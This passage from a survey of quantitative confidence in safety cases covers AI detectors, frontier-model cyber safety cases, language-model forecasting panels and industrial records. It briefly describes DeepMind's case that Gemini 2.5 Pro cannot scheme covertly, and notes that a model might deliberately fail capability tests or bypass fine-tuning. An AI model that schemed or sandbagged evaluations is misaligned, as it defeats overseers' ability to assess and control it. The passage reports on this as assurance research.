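A single serious gap now lowers belief below 0.1, as it should. But belief also falls from 0.81 to 0.56 when the safety case has more hazards, even though nothing is wrong with any of them. Nešić and colleagues consider this realistic, since a system with twenty imperfectly controlled hazards deserves less belief than a system with two. The drop would be less reasonable if an engineer had merely split one hazard into nineteen and given each part the same rating.

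The result also depends on how a team translates words into numbers. Nešić and colleagues took "very high" to mean 0.99 and "high" to mean 0.9. Moving twelve hazards from "very high" to "high" reduced belief in the top claim from 0.60 to 0.19. They leave setting a pass mark to future work and expect it to vary with the company, the system and the stage of development.

### How accurate the number would have to be

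The 2007 work by Bloomfield and colleagues shows why rough accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a system must fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Engineers sometimes collect evidence for a stricter claim, such as 1 in 10,000, and reason that they can be practically certain of the weaker one. Under the worst-case assumption from the first section, that the system always fails if the claim is wrong, this reasoning holds only if they are at least 99.91% confident in the stricter claim. At 99.5%, the failure probability could be about 1 in 200, five times the limit. If the requirement were 1 in 100,000, they would need more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that real experts would ever express that much or be believed if they did.

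The standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into bands, one of which covers failure probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Using milder assumptions, Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an expert whose best guess, 3 in 1,000, was in the middle of that band, but who thought much worse values possible. When the expert's confidence that the system met the band fell below about 67%, the average failure probability was in the next worse band.

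If a team relies on a calculated confidence in this way, the small doubt that remains is what matters. In the table of rules above, the same two inputs leave a doubt of 0.145 under one rule and 0.005 under another. The second doubt is 29 times smaller, and the team may have chosen that rule only because it believes two sets of tests are independent.

### Three kinds of validation

Researchers have used "validation" to mean showing that a method is mathematically consistent, that it agrees with what knowledgeable people think, or that it predicts which systems will later fail. The table shows the first two for five methods. None of the works discussed here compares calculated confidence with later failures.

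| Method | Mathematical consistency | Agreement with human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian network | Follows the rules of probability | No test found by Graydon and Holloway |
| Cyra and Górski's Dempster-Shafer method | Example reproduced with the inventors' software | Experiment with 31 students |
| Nair and colleagues' questionnaire | Underlying theory has four desirable properties | Opinions of 21 experts |
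| Nešić and colleagues' model | Formal definitions and the rules of probability | Changes as expected in four counterexamples |
| Assurance 2.0 | Standard results in probability, if the chosen rule suits the claims | Reasoned reply to the counterexamples |

Consistency is the easiest to establish, but it rules out very little. One of the four properties in the table is that if all the lower claims have the same grade, the claim above gets that grade too. Graydon and Holloway point out that much simpler rules, such as always taking the weaker of two grades, also have all four properties and give different answers. Similarly, specifying Certus in Lean can't show that a code inspection deserves "high" confidence.

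Comparing a calculated confidence with human judgement can expose an absurd result, and Graydon and Holloway relied on this comparison when they called a result implausible. But the inventors of five of the twelve methods suggested that their calculations would be more accurate than unaided judgement, and agreement with unaided judgement cannot show that. Experts also disagree with each other, as three doubters did with the other nine in the 2007 experiment.

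The kind practitioners need depends on what they want to do with the number. Someone comparing two versions of an argument may need only a method that ranks them correctly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend them only for comparison. Their later report gives an example of such a comparison, using figures they describe as "plucked from the air". In it, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, but only 13% of the time if the team first checks that the specification is testable. The comparison shows where another review might help.

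Even the ranking of two arguments can depend on the rule used to combine confidence values. Suppose one argument rests on two claims with confidences of 0.95 and 0.60, and another on two claims at 0.76 each. Averaging favours the first argument, by 0.775 to 0.76, while multiplying favours the second, by 0.578 to 0.57. Before relying on such comparisons, a team would want to know that different assessors reach similar results from the same argument, and that different sound arguments for the same system produce similar results. Graydon and Holloway proposed both tests. Researchers could carry them out without waiting for an accident, but a method that rated every argument "medium" would pass both.

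A team that uses a calculated confidence to decide on release needs evidence that the number predicts failures. Such evidence is hard to get because accidents are rare and companies keep their safety cases confidential. A more modest check would test the lower-level claims in a safety case. If engineers give 100 claims a confidence of 0.9, about ten should eventually prove false, and far more would show that the engineers were overconfident. A carmaker that retrains its pedestrian detector every month could gather such results fairly quickly, for instance by comparing each predicted false-alarm rate with the rate drivers then experience. This would test only the engineers' inputs. To test the rules that combine them, somebody would also have to record how often the higher-level claims proved false.

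## Trials on AI systems and the problem of finding the inputs

A team needs confidence values before it can use a rule for combining them. Testing a neural network produces thousands of successes and failures that are easy to count, but Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) caution that it is often unclear how such measurements relate to a safety requirement, or how much confidence they justify. Researchers who have tried numerical methods on AI systems have had less trouble with the counts than with the judgements that connect them to the real world.

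### From test counts to belief

An opinion in subjective logic divides a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If a test gives *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable results, the formulas are

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

The constant *W* determines how quickly uncertainty falls as results accumulate, and researchers usually set it to 2. Before any tests, uncertainty is 1. An opinion also includes a prior rate, usually 0.5, which is the share of the uncertainty that counts as belief when someone calculates a single probability.

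The table applies the formulas to two tests of the pedestrian detector. The last three rows use the probability distribution that corresponds to each opinion.

| | 98 of 100 pedestrians detected | 9,800 of 10,000 detected |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.9608 | 0.9798 |
| Disbelief | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0196 | 0.0002 |
| 95% range for the true detection rate | 93.0% to 99.4% | 97.7% to 98.3% |
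| Probability that it misses at most 7% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| Probability that it misses at most 1% | 8% | Almost 0% |

The larger test reduces the uncertainty by a factor of about 100. The formulas use only the two counts, so they would give the same result if the carmaker had taken all 10,000 pictures on sunny afternoons in one town. The remaining uncertainty of 0.0002 applies to how the detector would perform on more pictures of the same kind.

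The last two rows of the table show another problem. The belief of 0.98 is just the detection rate, but it can be mistaken for strong support for the claim that the detector is good enough. If the safety case allows the detector to miss at most 1% of pedestrians, the larger test shows that the claim is almost certainly false, yet belief stays at 0.98. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* uses counts this way to turn a cone detector's test results into a belief of 0.96 in the claim about its performance. A team can avoid the confusion by fixing the target first and then calculating the probability that the detector meets it.

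### Which machine-learning results can serve as inputs

Any result that compares successes with failures can be converted into an opinion. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) gives formulas for three kinds of result and applies them to a network that recognises traffic signs.

The simplest is the detection rate. In their test, the network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%, which gives a belief of 0.975 and an uncertainty of 0.004. To allow for the small sample, Herd and Burton suggest assuming a rate of 95.6%, the lower end of the range they calculate. (They call it a 95% range, but the figures match a 99% range.)

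Another usable result is calibration, meaning how well the network's confidence scores match what is in the images. Herd and Burton measure it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the truth. For a confidence score of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the sign is there and 0.81 if it is not. They treat good calibration as a reason to trust the detection rate, and multiply belief in the detection rate by belief in the calibration. This turns some of the belief into uncertainty and lowers the cautious estimate to 94%.

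The last is coverage, the share of listed combinations of conditions, such as fog at night on a wet road, that appear in the data. Herd and Burton did not measure coverage for their network, but tried a series of values to see how much it mattered. At 99% coverage, the lower end of the range was 91%. At 90% coverage, it was 70%, and the uncertainty was as high as if they had tested fewer than 20 images.

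This discount seems too severe. Suppose the missing conditions made up a tenth of all driving and the network recognised none of the signs in them. Starting from the cautious 94%, it would still recognise about 85% of signs overall. The discount is too lenient in another respect, because coverage is measured against a list of conditions that someone has chosen. A carmaker that left bicycles off its list could report full coverage even if it had no pictures of cyclists.

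Results from the road could address the worry that tests are unrepresentative. In the cone-detector study, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time while the car is driving, and its results update confidence in the claim. A frame counts as a failure if the network misses at least half of the cones within range. One violation lowers confidence immediately, while a period without violations raises it slowly. The researchers chose this method over a standard probability update to get a prompt warning.

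The monitor requires the true number of cones, which was available only because the researchers ran it in a simulator. A car on a real road has no list of the cones it has missed. The published rule also counts frames without cones as successes, so ten such frames produce a belief of 0.83 that the detector is working. An engineer would have to exclude these frames before using the results as evidence.

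An assessment that uses field data also needs an input for how often each situation occurs. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) estimates performance separately for each driving situation and weights the estimates by beliefs about how common the situations are. If the pedestrian detector finds 98% of people by day and 80% at dusk, it finds 96% overall when a tenth of driving is at dusk, but only 93% when three tenths is. The carmaker may know these detection rates much more accurately than it knows how often its customers drive at dusk.

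Many other results have no agreed conversion. An engineer might inspect which parts of an image influenced the network and conclude that it was responding to people and not to zebra crossings. This finding is relevant to claim A, but it is not a count of successes and failures. Herd and Burton write that such purely qualitative evidence needs further investigation, and that nobody has yet checked how well their calculated ranges capture the real uncertainty.

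### Putting a value on the missing link

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, also from Herd's group at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, makes the connection between evidence and claim an explicit input. For each argument step, somebody supplies two further opinions, one on how far to believe the claim if the evidence is sound and one on how far to believe it if the evidence is not sound.

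In ordinary probability, the calculation would be

P(claim) = P(evidence) × P(claim if evidence sound) + P(no evidence) × P(claim if evidence not sound),

where P(no evidence) is the probability that the evidence is not sound. Subjective logic does the same with opinions, so that uncertainty about the link carries over to the claim. In the paper's worked example, every link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if the evidence is sound, and complete disbelief if it is not. Belief in the claim is then belief in the evidence multiplied by 0.95.

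The next table uses the same arrangement for the step from the image tests to claim A. A team might choose a link belief of 0.95 if it had checked its images against a survey of real roads. If it had instead bought them from a supplier without records, it might choose 0.60 and leave the other 0.40 uncertain.

| Test result | Belief in the link | Belief in claim A | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
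| 98 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 9,800 of 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 98 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 9,800 of 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Running a hundred times as many tests raises belief in claim A by at most 0.02, while the better link raises it by more than 0.3. This improves on the bare counts because an assessor can see the 0.60 and ask the team to defend it, though that number is still a judgement. The paper suggests counting past cases where such data exist and otherwise converting experts' verbal ratings into numbers, but says that obtaining the opinions is not its focus.

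The three numbers in each opinion add up to 1, so a team has to supply only two of them. The four steps of the small pedestrian case need eight more opinions, or 16 more numbers. At the same rate, the 226 steps in Diemert and Weber's typical argument would need 452 opinions. The paper reduces the work by giving every link in its example the same values. It recommends strong disbelief as the cautious default when a team has little data about what happens if the evidence fails.

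Confidence falls quickly even when the links are good. With complete belief in all three evidence items, the worked example reaches a belief of only 0.86 in its top claim. With more realistic evidence, the result is 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

The calculation can also overstate confidence. When two sources support the same claim, the usual operator adds their evidence as if the sources were independent. The paper acknowledges that this assumption often fails for AI, where several measurements may come from one dataset or one model. Two measurements on the same 100 images would then reduce uncertainty as much as 200 separate images would.

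### A safety case about cyberattacks

Tests of a general-purpose language model are harder to connect to a claim about harm, because the harm depends on what people do with the model. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on part of a published safety case template for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The template's top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, mainly because the model cannot give attackers dangerous help.

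The calculated part of the argument deals with new kinds of attack, which developers cannot test for in advance. The claim is that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch off the model. Each of these three claims needs its evidence to support it and a sideclaim to hold, for example that a shutdown drill was realistic. That makes six components, and the seventh is the sideclaim that the three activities follow one another without delay.

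Barrett and colleagues first gave the seven components invented values between 0.6 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.17. The doubts (1 minus each value) add up to 1.5, so subtracting them from 1 gives −0.5, which the method treats as zero.

They then asked how confident a team would have to be in each component to reach 95% overall. If the confidence *p* is the same for all seven, multiplying the confidences gives *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is 0.9927. Adding the doubts gives 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* is 0.9929. Either way, the team needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, including the claim that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day.

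This fragment is a small part of a safety case. The table extends the calculation to 132 evidence items, the number in Diemert and Weber's typical argument. It also covers a team that has two independent lines of support, either of which would be enough. These extensions are illustrations and do not come from the trial.

| Argument | Confidence needed in each component, by multiplication | By adding doubts within each line |
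|---|---|---|
| Seven components, all necessary | 99.27% | 99.29% |
| 132 evidence items, all necessary | 99.961% | 99.962% |
| Two independent lines of seven components | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Two independent lines of 66 evidence items | 99.62% | 99.66% |

With 132 necessary items, the team's doubt about each can be at most about 1 in 2,600. If the team had only 99.3% confidence in each item, multiplying these confidences would give 40% confidence in the top claim, and adding the doubts would guarantee only 8%. These figures leave out doubts about the argument steps.

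Barrett and colleagues say that both calculations assume the components are independent, but only multiplication requires this. Overall confidence can be higher when the doubts overlap. For example, if one overworked team handles detection, revision and shutdown, the three claims may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case where all seven doubts coincide, 95% confidence in each component gives 95% confidence overall.

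Alternative lines of support help because both lines have to fail before the claim loses its support. Two independent lines at 78% confidence each give 95% together, so the confidence required in each of the seven components drops from 99.3% to about 96.4%. The second line adds no confidence if it shares all the weaknesses of the first.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to find independent lines of argument for an AI model. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It reasoned that the model would need both great stealth and awareness of its situation to do so, so lacking either ability would be enough to rule out such harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found moderate support for the claims that the model did poorly on each set of tests, but only weak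 support for the claims that it would lack the two abilities once deployed. Both lines of argument also relied on tests that a model might deliberately fail.

The reviewers decided against publishing point estimates because they considered the necessary probabilities "highly subjective", the evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". The review took six people about four person-months and did not assess confidence in the top claim, because too many doubts remained. A later example, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), also stopped before that stage, with part of its evidence still to be gathered.

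### Language models as a panel of experts

Barrett and colleagues propose using language models to supply the subjective probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds with human experts typically take three to four months. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes risk models in which experts have to estimate tens of quantities, each for five levels of AI capability. It uses both human and simulated panels.

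Barrett and colleagues' panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, and if the standard deviation of the answers was 10 percentage points or more, the copies received a summary and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave the most weight to the copies that changed their answers least. This rewards consistency, but it also gives extra weight to a copy that does not change its answer in response to a good counterargument.

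The validation test used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the trial. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, even though the humans sometimes had more than six months of additional news. The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, but this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

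A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If 35 of the 100 events had happened, a panel that answered 35% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one event from another. Barrett and colleagues found that their panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans did. Such caution may be sensible on news questions, but a safety case needs someone who can distinguish a 99.3% claim from a 95% one.

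The panel then estimated how likely eight doubts about the cyber safety case were to prove justified. Seven of its estimates lay between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, for the doubt that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, was 19%. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points. But the panel gave 71% to the doubt that cyber risks "may outpace monitoring", and it is hard to think of an event that would show whether that figure was right. The trial also did not use the panel to estimate values for the fragment's seven components, so those values remained invented.

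### Whether repeatable estimates are accurate

Lorenz and Fritz tested newer models on quantities with known values. They hid the success rate of one AI agent on a published cybersecurity benchmark and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average across three benchmarks. Predicting the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

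A typical error of 5 points is impressive for many purposes, but the cyber fragment allows a doubt of only 0.7 points per component, so an estimate with that error cannot show that a team has reached 99.3%. The panellists also underestimated their own errors, since the ranges they gave contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Their accuracy depended heavily on recognising the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of both agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true values fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. Restoring the agents' names reversed most of the drop. A carmaker's new pedestrian detector has no public reputation, so a panel would have to rely entirely on the documents the carmaker supplied.

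Members of a panel can also make the same mistake. In a question about ransomware, the briefing gave the share of victims who pay as 30% and the amount they pay as $550,000. The question concerned only that amount, but four of the five panellists on each of two models started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz traced the misunderstanding by reading the written reasoning. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Running the original question again would probably have produced the same error, and the agreement among panellists would have made the wrong estimate look more reliable.

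Agreement among the panellists is weak evidence because they have so much in common. In the ransomware study, different roles on the same model gave answers that differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 after it. The same role on different models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 after it. Fifty roles on one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to fifty independent ones. A team that wants to know how uncertain an estimate is would learn more by comparing the answers several models give before discussion.

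Human panels are not a reliable standard either. In an earlier study, two panels of cybersecurity experts differed by an average of 16.6 points on the same questions, while GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them. A simulated panel may therefore be no worse than a human one for a rough estimate, and it is much easier to rerun when the evidence changes. Its written reasoning can also expose an ambiguous claim before anyone relies on the figure. But neither kind of panel has been shown to be accurate enough to estimate the small remaining doubts on which a release decision might depend.

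### A crack detector assessed without probabilities

A team could stop asking for percentages if nobody can defend the difference between 95% and 99%. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) label every claim true, false or uncertain. They presented the method at ESREL, a European safety and reliability conference, with the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs.

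An assessor may call a claim at the bottom of the argument true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. Four conditions must hold:

- The evidence points consistently in one direction, there is enough of it, and somebody has looked for evidence against the claim.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial, and the team has looked for hidden assumptions.
- It comes from a trusted source without a conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified it.
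- The team used recognised methods correctly, or independent experts have approved the new ones.

If the knowledge is weaker, the team may still treat the claim as an assumption, provided somebody can enforce it or detect when it fails. Otherwise the claim is uncertain.

The values then pass up the argument by logical rules. A claim that needs all its supports is false if any of them is false, and uncertain if one is uncertain and the others are true. Hafver and colleagues add a rule for the justification of a step. The upper claim takes the value its supports give it if the justification is true, but is uncertain if the justification is false or uncertain, even if all its supports are true.

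The top claim about the crack detector is that it finds cracks in images as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The direct evidence is that, in a set of test images, it finds about as many cracks as experts do. Hafver and colleagues accept this evidence as strong and, for the sake of the example, assume that the test images resemble those the tool will receive in use. But experts may find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person than when they look at photographs of it. Nobody has the evidence to dismiss this defeater, so the justification is uncertain, and therefore the top claim is too.

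More test images could not change this result, because they would only improve the comparison between the tool and experts looking at photographs. The team would have to send experts to real structures and compare what they find there with what they find in photographs. The pedestrian detector has a similar problem, because its test images may not resemble the road. Until the carmaker resolves that doubt, claim A will remain uncertain whether the detector has had 100 tests or 10,000.

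The method also avoids the averaging problem that Graydon and Holloway demonstrated with their 21-hazard example. Under three-valued logic, an assessor who noticed the one bad proof would have to call the top claim uncertain.

The drawback is that the result carries little information. A case with one small doubt and a case with fifty serious ones both come out as uncertain, and a manager cannot tell from the result which doubt to tackle first. Hafver and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties, and that the team should refine it instead. That standard is demanding for machine learning, where some doubt about unfamiliar inputs always remains. A team would probably turn many of those doubts into assumptions, and the system's safety would then depend on whether anyone monitored those assumptions.

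Hafver and colleagues describe a version with probabilities that could rank the doubts, but advise against using it. If a step is unjustified, this version gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. With 98% confidence in the test results and 60% in their relevance, the claim's probability is 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40, or about 79%. They warn that such a figure looks more precise than the knowledge supports.

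Even without percentages, the method relies on assessors' judgement. Two assessors could disagree about whether there is enough evidence or whether a source is trustworthy, and a disagreement about one item of evidence could change the top claim from true to uncertain. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases, so nobody knows how often that would happen.

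## Records of real projects and the rules they answered to

Project records can be more exact than interviews, which depend on memory. Few records show how long anyone spent examining a safety argument or what they found, but reports on a particle accelerator and an operating system include some of these details. Neither system relies on AI. Both teams used defeaters to look for weaknesses in their own arguments.

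### The machine protection system at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, sends two beams of particles around a 27-kilometre ring at nearly the speed of light. A single beam carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam can wreck equipment. About 4,000 monitors detect escaping particles, and the machine protection system has to remove the beams from the ring within 400 microseconds of a failure.

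Millet, Diemert and colleagues published an assurance case for this system in *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (2023). Four engineers had built the case from public documents, years after the collider began running. The complete diagram has just over 500 elements. The 330 in the earlier table of published sizes leaves out items such as background notes and headings.

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) reports that the work took 91.9 working days. At eight hours a day, that is about 735 hours, or nearly an hour and a half per element, including the time the engineers spent learning about the system. Neither report describes calculating confidence. If Diemert and Weber's estimate of 14 hours for the Bayesian network method were right, doing so would have added about 2% to the effort. At half an hour per evidence item, it would have added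 about 9%.

Viger and colleagues call the effort spent on the case negligible compared with the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. Almost any document would seem negligible by that standard. A carmaker would compare 92 working days with the time its safety engineers have before the next release. The 92 days appear to exclude the hours of the three senior CERN experts who reviewed the case.

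The engineers wrote 105 defeaters and sorted them by how well the public documents dealt with each. CERN's experts moved 27 to another category, usually after pointing to a safeguard that the engineers had missed or not fully understood. That left ten defeaters that the experts accepted as relevant but the documents did not cover in detail.

Millet and colleagues call these ten defeaters "unmitigated risks", while Viger and colleagues conclude only that the public documents did not detail them. The second description is safer because CERN may have dealt with some of them in internal documents. The ten defeaters show that outsiders can find real doubts about a mature system, but CERN may already have known about some or all of them.

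Viger and colleagues also calculate that the engineers found 102 of the 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%. CERN's experts supplied the other six by restoring two that the engineers had dismissed, turning three claims into defeaters and adding a new one. The 108 include only doubts that someone in one of the two groups thought of. A danger that nobody imagined would not have lowered the percentage, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop looking.

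Defeaters were particularly useful for finding connections between parts of the system. One engineer could show that the absorbers would withstand a normal beam, but not that the beam would be normal, because another subsystem monitored the beam. The team recorded the gap as a defeater and found the answer in a colleague's branch of the argument. All six links between branches arose this way.

The engineers would do some things differently. They had used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same transfer of information, and reviewers could not tell whether the differences were deliberate, so the team later had to standardise the wording. Their software also lacked a good way to trace the effects of a change, and having one would have saved work in the later stages. Viger and colleagues note that teams normally write a case during development, when people remember their reasons and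 can still change the design.

In 2010, when the collider was new, CERN hired Critical Systems Labs, the company that later led the assurance case, for a narrower task, reviewing the design of the beam monitors. The company's report, Critical Systems Labs (2011), states that CERN did not expect a complete safety analysis. A research collaboration produced the full argument more than a decade later.

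### BlackBerry QNX's operating system

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system certified for safety-critical products, including cars. In six rounds of work between 2010 and 2016, the company wrote every safety case twice. Hobbs explains that one version used Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram, because outside auditors expected it. The other was a Bayesian network, intended to convince the company's own engineers. Hobbs had helped to develop the Bayesian method, and this account is a rare record of a numerical method in regular industrial use.

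Auditors accepted all six cases. For the 2018 certification, the company used defeaters instead and found more than 20 problems that it had missed. Some were trivial, but others needed changes that would take time, and the company sent 13 "concession requests" to the certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each request, the company admitted a departure from the standard and set out a plan for correcting it, with regular progress reports.

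Programmers had to publish the results of an automatic check for programming errors when they submitted a change for review. The team found that they did this for the original submission, but not always for the corrected version if a reviewer sent the change back. The team also found that a regular bulletin about safety-related bugs sometimes reached customers late, and that tests with deliberately injected faults did not fully represent the random errors that occur in use.

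Hobbs writes that ordinary audits could have found all of these examples but had not. He attributes the difference to the question mentioned earlier, which asked engineers for exceptions to a process. The episode shows that several years of calculating confidence had not revealed these problems, but it doesn't show that the calculation did harm, since a team could ask that question and still use a Bayesian network. The comparison is not controlled, because nobody applied both methods to the same release.

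QNX no longer saw a need for two versions, since the new one satisfied both the auditors and its own engineers. Hobbs calls this a significant reduction in work but doesn't say how many hours it saved. The company was still exploring ways to give parts of the argument numerical weights, although Hobbs warns that rough inputs such as "about 60%" can produce an output of 78.73662772635%.

### Two accounts of AI in cars

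Waymo has published much more about how it examines its safety case than about what it found. Favarò and colleagues describe a table that lists each argument in ordinary language beside its evidence. Two more columns record the argument's limits and the counterarguments, including alternatives that Waymo rejected and its reasons. This makes the table similar to a method based on defeaters. Safety experts who did not develop the testing methods write the case. The people responsible for those methods then check it, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

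Waymo later added scores, which Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing a Safety Case*. They rate each claim on whether the company has specified a suitable process and on whether it can demonstrate that staff applied it. A carmaker with written rules for choosing test images but no record that anyone had followed them might do well on the first and badly on the second. They rate the status of each evidence item separately. They intend the results mainly for internal decisions about improvement and call the approach "not conclusive on its own".

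Favarò and colleagues describe their account as "a methods paper, not a results paper". It does not report which claims were poorly supported, how many problems the reviewers found or how long the reviewers took. Waymo states that missing a target delays approval, but gives no example of a delay. An outsider can therefore judge whether the procedure is sensible, but not whether it has ever stopped a release. This secrecy may protect legitimate trade secrets, but it matters more because Waymo proposed to the US government in 2021 that the first step in regulating driverless cars should be for manufacturers to certify their own safety cases.

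The SMIRK pedestrian-braking project, by contrast, made its whole safety case public, but no company's launch date depended on the result. Viger and colleagues point out that the project did not measure the case's cost or effectiveness. Of the AI cases discussed so far, only the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case has a record of the effort it took.

### The Nimrod Review

A safety case can have all the usual reviews and still be useless, as the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry into the crash mentioned in the first section. The aircraft had caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air. BAE Systems had prepared its safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

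Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when it handed over its work, and had not made this clear to its customer. QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

The Nimrod case therefore had an author, a customer and an independent reviewer, as many current procedures require, but none of them was determined to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous. Hobbs cites Haddon-Cave's review as a warning about engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe, and QNX asked its question about exceptions in direct response to that danger. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be short and "home-grown", meaning that the people who operate a system should help write them. Outsiders wrote the CERN case, but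 the experts who ran the machine corrected it.

### Why finding problems can be unwelcome

Before QNX adopted defeaters, it obtained its certificates without any of the 20 problems coming up. Afterwards, it had to report 13 of its own shortcomings and promise to correct them. The product became safer, but QNX initially faced more work and an awkward conversation with the certification body. Hobbs concedes that the method "may not be good when trying to push an inadequate product through certification".

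In an invented example, a project manager expects the assessment of the pedestrian detector to take two weeks, with a one in five chance of finding that the test images contain too few cyclists. Collecting new images, retraining and testing would then take another 20 weeks. The expected delay is 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 weeks, four of which come from the possibility of finding a fault. A tool that halved the assessment time would reduce the expected delay only to five weeks.

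The delay may be well worth it for the company, because a fault found once the cars are on the road could lead to a recall or a death. But the company may judge the manager on the launch date. None of the project records shows a manager refusing an assessment for this reason, so we don't know how often this happens. Still, the incentive fits the interviewees' remarks about companies that treat safety work as a hindrance.

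### What the rules require

A standard or law could give the manager a reason to do a proper assessment by making release depend on it. The main rules for cars and the English health service all require some form of safety evidence, and most require a safety case. None prescribes how to calculate confidence in the safety argument or how high that confidence must be.

| Rule | What it requires | Numbers involved |
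|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, for electronics and software in cars | A safety case and an assessment by people who are more independent for more critical systems | Target rates for random hardware failures |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in cars | An assurance argument for the AI system, and an evaluation of that argument | Performance targets suited to the system |
| UL 4600, for autonomous vehicles | A safety case that covers a long list of topics, with independent assessment | Indicators of safety performance |
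| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Risk management, testing and technical documentation | Test thresholds set in advance by the provider |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160, for health software in England | A clinical safety case from the manufacturer and another from the organisation using the product | Ratings of the risk from each hazard |

These numbers describe the system or its risks. For example, the ISO 26262 target at the highest level of criticality is fewer than 10 dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours. Engineers could calculate a lower rate from unreliable data and have little reason to believe it. The standard's definition of a safety case, quoted in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), requires an argument that the safety requirements are complete and satisfied by evidence from development. The definition does not specify how confident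 anyone must be in that argument, and the standard leaves its quality for human assessors to judge.

The EU AI Act comes closest to setting a numerical pass mark. It requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and to reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable. The provider chooses thresholds that suit the system's purpose. A provider could meet a sensible threshold on unrepresentative test data, a weakness that a confidence assessment should reveal. The Act affects cars mostly indirectly, because EU lawmakers must take its high-risk requirements into account in future vehicle rules.

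UL 4600 sets out a minimum list of topics but, as Favarò and colleagues note, lets companies choose how to build and structure the safety case. This freedom helps companies with unusual systems, but it also means that a team could meet the standard without using any of the numerical methods. Favarò and colleagues developed Waymo's credibility assessment partly because there was no agreed way to establish credibility. Two years later, Waymo still saw no industry consensus on how a company should show that its vehicles were ready.

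### Assurance work left undone in the NHS

The National Health Service in England offers an unusual measure of how much required safety work organisations leave out. Under the DCB0129 standard, a manufacturer of health software must prepare a clinical safety case for its product. Under DCB0160, each hospital or other organisation that uses the product must prepare its own, because the risks depend on how staff use it. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees the work.

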